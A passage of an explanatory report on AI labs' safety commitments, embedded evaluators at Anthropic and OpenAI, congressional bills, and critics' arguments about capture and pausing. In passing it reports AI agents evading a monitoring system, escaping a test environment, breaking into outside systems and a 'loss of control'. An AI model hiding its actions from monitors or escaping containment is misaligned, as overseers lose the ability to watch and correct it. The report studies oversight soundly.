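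| If a lab doesn't comply | The authorities could stop training, use or release | Not stated |

Diario TI notes that Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure. OpenAI's measure could help define the levels in Amodei's proposed law. Without a law, Alder and Birch would have the same temptation to break an agreement under OpenAI's proposal. Publishing perplexity figures might still help them a little by making progress harder to hide.

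Leaders of two other companies said much less about how to enforce a limit. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said in an interview that there was "no path forward without regulation".

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are the part of these plans that the companies have put into practice. In September, Amodei promised them access similar to what employees who assess risk have. 24 Chasa's *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект* reports that they would also be free to publish their main conclusions about risks, incidents and their own access without editorial control by the company.

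Reuters reported in October that early in the negotiations, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, and on 15 October it announced an agreement with METR, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. The last exclusion matters most for safety. Anthropic worries that architecture details could leak, because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it says it will generally try to share them when the risk at issue justifies it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants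 s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even the other METR researchers who work with Anthropic can't see what the six are doing.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
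- In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can still require redactions.
- In the highest tier, they also get employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator there so far, Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

METR's access comes close to what Amodei promised, but SecureBio's falls short because Anthropic must approve SecureBio's report before publication, which gives Anthropic editorial control. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the current review.

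Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision also has a flaw that the company can't fix alone. A regulator chooses the examiners who work inside a bank, and the bank can't remove them, whereas Anthropic chose METR itself. The company requires its evaluators to be financially independent and to hold no stake in it, which removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that wants to keep its access still has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

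### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI had tried a small version of this before Altman made his promise. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and worked on computers that stayed in the building.

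With inside access, the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed.

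Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They had six days on site in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the volume of material forced the investigators to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Evaluators can therefore be granted good access and still lack the time to use it.

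Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, described agreements for four organisations. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo Research at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control |
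| Main limits on access | No customer data, privileged legal information or model architecture | Only what falls within an agreed scope; no access to Slack, the staff messaging system |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | With approved staff; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may dispute publicly | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion; Apollo may explain the effect |

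Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. That right can show readers where the gaps are, but it can't fill them. For instance, an employee who has noticed something worrying may not want OpenAI to know beforehand about a conversation with an outsider.

METR is also working at OpenAI, on narrower terms than at Anthropic. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and may set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that the arrangement was "less expansive" than what METR had proposed in October. OpenAI can't attribute the difference to a lack of suitable evaluators, because METR has broader access at Anthropic.

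The other two assessors have more limited roles. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones report that Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and look for gaps, using approved models, documents and researchers. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings. thezvi compares this to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests the firm values its independence.

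NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said assessors may ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. This is a reasonable defence of starting small, but Altman did not describe a small start in September.

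OpenAI tied the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. California sued the company that week, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### The bills in Congress

Evaluators still need a company's consent for access, and only a law could change that. Congress had not passed one by early December. The table shows the main proposals and the last reported status of each. Neither Google nor Meta had a reported position on any of them.

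| Proposal | What it would do | OpenAI | Anthropic | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan framework, in the House | Put federal duties on frontier developers and limit some state laws | Supports it | No position reported; wants states free to go further in most areas | The sponsors still disagreed about state laws on 1 December |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks, in the Senate | Address catastrophic risks | Supports them | Sceptical | Still taking shape in mid-September |
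| Banks–Schiff bill, in the Senate | Let AI companies share information about certain dangers without breaking antitrust law | Says it needs no waiver to work with rivals on safety | No position reported; Amodei says some coordination needs government support | Part of the annual defence bill by mid-September, according to one unnamed source |
| Sanders's ban | Prohibit superintelligent AI | No position reported; wants limits that can rise | No position reported; Amodei opposes stopping AI development | Sanders planned to introduce it in late September |

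On 15 September, Lehane described OpenAI's approach as "Whatever we can get through", NDTV Profit reports. That flexibility could help a bill pass, but the Senate proposal was still under negotiation, so supporting it did not commit OpenAI to any particular duty. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, describe OpenAI as the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, which appear to be the same negotiations. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself.

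The bill from Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is narrower than pacing would require. It would protect the sharing of information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Under the bill, Alder could warn Birch that a model had escaped its test environment. But if the two then agreed to delay their next models until March, the bill might not protect that agreement.

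Lehane said OpenAI had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver, although in June the company had asked Congress for "legal certainty" about such cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of a request for an exemption. He accused the companies of wanting barriers to protect them from challengers.

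When Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, called for urgent action on AI safety, he found an unlikely ally in Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence goes further than either essay of 30 November. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, but they want to keep building more capable AI. The ban would need a workable definition of superintelligence, and OpenAI's trouble with perplexity shows how hard that is to write.

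The White House remained hostile to binding limits. In September Trump called fears of human extinction "a hoax", two weeks before he signed the voluntary accord. David Sacks, co-chair of his council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, arguing that large labs can absorb its fixed costs but start-ups can't. Amodei's five principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers this objection, though a start-up would face the costs once it got close.

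The Democrats' victories in the November elections made a safety law more likely, mostly by changing who controls the agenda. When the new Congress meets in January, John Thune will no longer be majority leader, and Lori Trahan will belong to the majority in the House. Bills the old Congress has not passed will lapse, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and would need 11 to override a Trump veto if every senator votes.

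## Are the companies sincere, and is what they offer enough?

The new Congress will have to decide how much of the labs' advice to take. Some critics tell members that the labs want regulation because it will keep competitors out, earn goodwill with little effort, help sell shares or distract from harm that AI already does. Others accept that Amodei and Altman may mean what they say, but think their plans would still leave the danger far too high.

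### Regulatory capture

David Sacks has pressed the charge of regulatory capture longest. In October 2025 he blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Safety rules bring costs that don't depend on a company's size, such as audits, lawyers and risk reports.
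2. Large labs can easily bear those costs.
3. New companies can't, so they stay out or fall behind.
4. The large labs therefore gain from the rules, and they exaggerate the danger to get them.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), drew a similar conclusion in September 2026 about companies that ask for both regulations and an antitrust exemption. He accused them of seeking barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, called the proposal the latest of several attempts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape the rules.

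The first three steps are easy to check with an example. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year. The American Conservative reports a higher figure, saying that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. Anthropic is rich and chose to spend that much, so the figure is better read as an upper bound than as the cost of compliance. For the large company, the table uses the $65 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was heading for in August, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*. The other two companies are invented, and all three train models above SB 53's computing threshold.

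| Annual revenue | $20 million as a share of revenue | $200 million as a share of revenue | Main duties under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% | Yes |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 33% | Yes |
| $50 million | 40% | 400% | No |

Sacks is right that a fixed cost is a far greater burden on a smaller company. For the company with $600 million in revenue, the burden is about 108 times Anthropic's. But the smallest company, which the cost would ruin, is exempt from the main duties. His argument therefore applies much better to a challenger that has just crossed the threshold than to a start-up.

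Even for the challenger, comparing the law's cost with revenue overstates the barrier. A company trying to reach the frontier might spend $1.5 billion a year on research while earning very little. An extra $20 million would add 1.3 percent to that budget, so the price of chips and researchers keeps out far more competitors than the audit does. If the law cost $200 million, it would add 13 percent, which might well deter investors.

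Sacks also objects to Anthropic's proposed threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his complaint that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what leading models now use, so the rules would reach smaller firms and independent developers. The complaint leaves out the other half of the test in Anthropic's June framework, a minimum for revenue or research spending. His worry is more plausible for later years. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that Anthropic wants to review the criteria every year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on capability, because dangerous models will probably become cheaper to train. If legislators dropped the revenue and spending tests at the same time, a small company with a dangerous model would lose its exemption.

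Delay may favour large labs more than fees do. Sacks predicts a "DMV for AI", where models would queue for tests as American drivers queue for licences. A large lab can live on sales of its existing models while it waits, but a start-up with one product and six months of cash may not survive. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) warns that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new major airline in 40 years. But that board judged whether the market needed another airline, which invites protection of existing ones, whereas a safety agency would judge whether a model is dangerous. Kahn points out that many industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture.

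The fourth step, about motives, is the weakest. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing for a model. Their opposition counts against the idea that large labs welcome regulation in general, but it fits a narrower theory that they resist rules for themselves and want rules for their rivals. To support that theory, Sacks would need a case of a lab trying to remove an exemption for small firms, and the disputes over SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act produced no public example. In August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", Kahn reports.

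Anthropic also has reason to doubt that it would control a regulator. According to thezvi, in *AI #173*, the government froze two of its models in June over a supposed way around their safeguards that amounted to asking one of them to fix insecure code. Anthropic still went on to ask for a power to block models, though one with a defined procedure. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes Sacks in May 2025 calling loss of control a legitimate worry, but one "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for". AI agents have since broken into outside companies' systems, which adds to the evidence, though how much alarm it justifies is still disputed.

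Labs can also influence the people who judge them, a kind of capture that exemptions don't prevent. Sacks calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. Exempting small firms may make capture worse, because only the few companies a rule covers have much reason to lobby the regulator. A government could reduce the problem by assigning evaluators itself and drawing them from a wider pool.

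Sacks proposed his own test of sincerity on 13 September, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He told Amodei and Altman that they had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. He said that they would earn goodwill if they did, and that people would otherwise know they were after regulatory capture. OpenAI paused some training later that month, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November. Sacks responded to Anthropic's essay on the delay, "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious". He had warned them not to make slowing down conditional on regulation, but Anthropic had attached no such condition.

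His test also assumes that the two labs can slow down without losing their position. But in August, Ferguson had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and thought the cost of building a competitive model was falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, a lab that slows down alone will be overtaken, which is the labs' reason for wanting a rule that binds everybody.

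Ferguson's description also provides a baseline for judging regulatory capture later. After the state laws have been in force for a few years, economists could compare mid-sized developers' spending on compliance with their spending on research, and count how many new companies reach the frontier. If that number fell while models kept getting cheaper to build, regulation would be a likely cause.

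### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Critics say the labs' support for regulation is cheap talk, because the labs gain goodwill by endorsing regulation in general and then resist particular bills. After Amodei published his second essay, Sacks asked in a post whether Amodei was unaware of what his own lobbyists had been pushing for. The post, as Freedom Bunker quotes it, doesn't name a bill or a lobbyist.

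Altman asked the Senate to require licences in 2023, but the next year OpenAI opposed a state bill even though it did not require them. OpenAI took no public position on SB 53 until California had passed it, and then said only that the company could "live with it".

An example with invented numbers shows how much such behaviour should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. Both kinds of company would say they favour regulation, so hearing it changes nothing. But suppose a sincere company would endorse a given bill 60 percent of the time and an insincere one 20 percent. An endorsement then raises the chance that the company is sincere to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 percent, and a refusal lowers it to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or about 33 percent. The endorsement triples the odds of sincerity, while the refusal only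 halves them, because sincere companies also turn down bills they think are badly drafted.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and both companies' endorsements of the Illinois law are therefore some evidence of sincerity. They would be stronger evidence if those laws had required more, since an insincere company will also accept a law that burdens it little. A bill with a power to block models would be a better test, but no such bill was before Congress when Amodei called for that power in June.

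Conrad Stosz once led CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and now works for Transluce. In Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), he says the companies are setting their own terms for audits and choosing their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from the government agency equipped to provide it. This accurately describes what the companies have put in place, but it is unfair to OpenAI's June blueprint, which would have made CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, criticised the White House accord in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure".

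The labs can reply that some of their decisions have hurt their business. Anthropic gave up part of its lead by delaying a model, and it is forgoing sales by holding back new releases. Amodei can also argue that stricter rules written earlier might have missed the real dangers.

Each company could settle much of the argument by publishing the amendments it wants to a particular bill, as Anthropic did with SB 1047. Legislators could then compare the list with what the company's lobbyists request in private. The labs can do this for the bills that sponsors reintroduce in January.

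### Stock listings and elections

The Associated Press wrote on 27 September that the companies stood to gain from their warnings because Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public and midterm elections were about five weeks away. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors and prepare for a change in the political climate. By presenting themselves as the safest bet, the two companies could also attract the capital and chips that smaller competitors need.

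Anthropic needed money. Townhall puts the company's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion. It also cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's share prospectus would list a public backlash against AI as a risk. A reputation for caution might reduce that risk.

But Amodei had been giving similar warnings since 2023. Alberto observes that he called for safety regulation long before he could impose it on anyone. There were also other possible explanations in the autumn of 2026. The attack on Hugging Face had happened in July, and on 8 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a public warning about the danger.

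The market's reaction doesn't suggest a clever sales campaign either. After Amodei's September essay, shares in SoftBank, which owned about 13 percent of OpenAI, closed 10.7 percent below the previous week's level, according to Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Gets a Push From Anthropic and OpenAI*. NDTV Profit reported in a mid-September headline that OpenAI was putting the brakes on its 2026 listing as Altman raised the alarm, which would be odd if he had raised it to sell shares.

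Amodei published his second, more demanding essay on 30 November, after the elections and after Anthropic had gone public. The company was by then worth about $1.5 trillion, by the estimate in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). A listed company still cares about its share price, and Anthropic's rose that day. But the theory that the warnings were meant to serve the elections and the stock listing doesn't explain why they grew stronger after both had passed. Those events may have affected the timing of the companies' warnings within the autumn, but they probably weren't the reason for them.

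There will be better evidence about whether the companies are sincere if Anthropic starts to lose customers because of its pause on new releases. Dated internal documents would also help, and California's lawsuit might reveal some of OpenAI's.

### Extinction and present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from dangers that exist today. Her main example was military AI, which she said was already being used to kill people. The article also lists surveillance, the environmental effects of data centres and uncontrolled hacking. The argument depends on the assumptions that public attention is limited, that warnings of extinction use up much of it, and that the companies prefer this because they are more comfortable discussing a future catastrophe than their current contracts.

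The charge doesn't fit hacking, since Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. It is also incomplete, because he discusses job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons at length in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes wage insurance for people who have to take lower-paid work, and wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human oversight. He also says Anthropic has pledged to cover increases in electricity prices that its data centres cause.

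Shoker's case is stronger when applied to the laws he proposes. His June essay would let the government block a model only for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the others worse. An agency couldn't block a model for being used by an army to choose targets or by police to watch protesters. His five November principles have no rule on either use. His essays leave the harms Shoker describes to later policy but offer a draft law on the dangers of future models.

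Some legislators have worked on both. Newsom signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, and the California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September included one to protect children who use companion chatbots. Researchers could test the claim properly by checking whether hearings and bills on military use, surveillance and jobs became rarer as warnings of extinction became more common. They could also ask whether the labs accept any limits on their military sales.

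Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who does fear extinction, has almost the opposite worry. He told the Associated Press that the companies' talk serves to "dissipate and redirect this political will," which could have produced something useful.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei worries about AI but builds it anyway. He argues that many companies and countries can build it, and that they would continue if Anthropic stopped. How dangerous AI is depends on how carefully they work, and he thinks a careful company can influence this from inside the industry. Rivals can copy its published safety techniques, and customers, journalists and recruits can push them to match its practices. Detailed public accounts of a model's risks also help society supervise the whole industry.

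Amodei says a race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

Some of the record supports him. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's, and within a day of Amodei's promise to admit embedded evaluators, Altman made the same promise. Karnofsky (2024) defended the early frameworks in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, before Anthropic rewrote its own. He compared them to the first version of a product, which a company releases unfinished and then improves. Waiting for mature research could take decades, he argued, so critics should judge a framework less by its rigor than by how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the open questions. Resolving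 those questions matters more, because a company can also revise a framework by deleting its hardest promise.

Companies can copy a rival's weaker safety practices as well as its stronger ones. Four leading labs have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and the evaluators at OpenAI got less access than METR did at Anthropic. Imitation probably works best for practices that are cheap or attractive to recruits. It is less likely to make a company stop selling its best product, and Amodei doesn't claim that it will. He wrote in November that only a law could make every company comply.

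Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier encourages its rivals to copy its safety practices, but also to build superintelligence sooner. He considers this a bad trade because he finds Anthropic's standards "still woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that the strategy works to some extent from second place, so Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic needs to lead. He also suspects that some recruits praise a safety practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which could mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

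Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so the overall effect of its strategy remains uncertain, but the views of its own safety researchers are informative. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said the industry was "gambling with our lives" and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10 percent. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put it above 10 percent the next day. He also acknowledged that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop one. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months at most, according to Townhall, but Hubinger, the most senior supporter of his view, had been there longer and stayed in his job.

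These percentages are personal judgements, but if they are even roughly right, a company can follow its safety practices faithfully and still be taking a risk that no regulator would accept in another industry.

### Slowing down or stopping

Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, because he believes companies can build AI safely, and because a pause would delay AI's benefits. The last reason is personal as well as economic. His September essay recounts that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, faster progress would save many people who would die during a pause.

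A rough calculation shows that the benefits of AI can't alone decide whether to pause its development. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a one-year pause delayed cures that would have saved a third of them, or 20 million people. With 8 billion people alive, the pause would save as many lives as it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by 20 million / 8 billion, or a quarter of a percentage point. Anyone who believes Hubinger's figure would expect a useful pause to reduce the risk by much more than that. The more important question is whether a pause would make people safer, and it might make them less safe if a less careful country took the lead.

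Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, agrees with Amodei that China matters but reaches a different conclusion. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues as follows:

1. Making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are not just a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI.
2. The US lead over China is far shorter than that. (Amodei himself puts it at 6 to 12 months at most.)
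3. The United States therefore can't slow down for long enough on its own, and probably needs an international agreement.
4. It should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refuses, American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing their lead.

Lifland supports Amodei's proposals on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, and he would give the government the power to block models. But he objects that the whole package would gain too little time. The AI Futures Project estimated how long each of Anthropic's measures would delay two milestones. Its median results are below.

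| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait before a new model may help to build the next | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The estimates for the longer wait are generous, since they assume the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. All the figures are very uncertain.

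They still pose a problem for Amodei by his own standards. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period would provide at most five months. The rest would have to come from his fifth principle, which ties further progress to safety standards that nobody has written yet. Lifland would rather cap the computing power a lab may use for AI research.

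Mowshowitz worries less about the length of the delay than about what happens after a bad test result. He notes that the major labs already test their models and pay outsiders to test them too, so a law requiring tests changes little unless someone must act on the results. He also doesn't see how to write a requirement for risk reports that Meta or xAI couldn't satisfy with an empty document.

Events could settle some of these disagreements. If METR reported an unacceptable danger at Anthropic and the company carried on, Mowshowitz would have his proof. A serious American offer to China would show whether an agreement is as unrealistic as Amodei assumes. The pace of alignment research over the next year is harder to measure, but it matters most for Lifland's first step.

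### Opposite remedies

Legislators can't satisfy all of these critics, because those who fear regulatory capture and those who fear catastrophe want to change the labs' proposals in opposite directions.

| | Critics who fear capture | Critics who find the plans too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and models to cover | Fewer, leaving small custom models alone | More, since people can download small models and remove their safeguards |
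| Approval before release | None; rely on liability and the market | Required, with a duty to act on bad results |
| Pace | Each lab may slow down if it wishes | A pause and an international agreement, or a permanent ban |

Sacks holds the views in the middle column. Those in the last column come from several people, who don't all agree. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wants the permanent ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). VandeHei and Allen attribute the concern about small models to AI safety advocates. Being attacked from both sides doesn't show that Anthropic has found the right balance. Sacks's remedy would be disastrous if Hubinger's estimate of the danger is correct, and Lifland's would waste years of progress if the danger is mostly imaginary.

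A few changes would please both groups and could leave the rule as strict as before. Both distrust evaluators chosen by the labs, so a government could appoint the evaluators instead. It could also fund them with a levy that rises with revenue, which would remove the fixed cost central to the capture argument. At a rate of 0.05 percent, Anthropic would pay $32.5 million a year on revenue of $65 billion, and the company earning $600 million would pay $300,000.

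American meat inspection shows why the motives of a rule's supporters don't determine whether the rule is good. Malone News recounts that the large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to them. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the large packers got taxpayers to keep paying for the inspectors, while their smaller competitors had to meet the new requirements. The law was meant to make meat safer, and the packers' profits don't show whether it did, though Malone News treats the episode as a plain case of capture. Critics' interests don't make their arguments wrong either, even though Sacks is a venture capitalist and Gomez runs a competitor of Anthropic's.

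A company's motives matter more when a rule leaves the decisions to it. If Anthropic writes its own framework, chooses its evaluators and decides when a risk is acceptable, the public depends heavily on the character of the people who run it and of their successors. Amodei's sincerity matters much less if an agency with its own scientists can stop a model.
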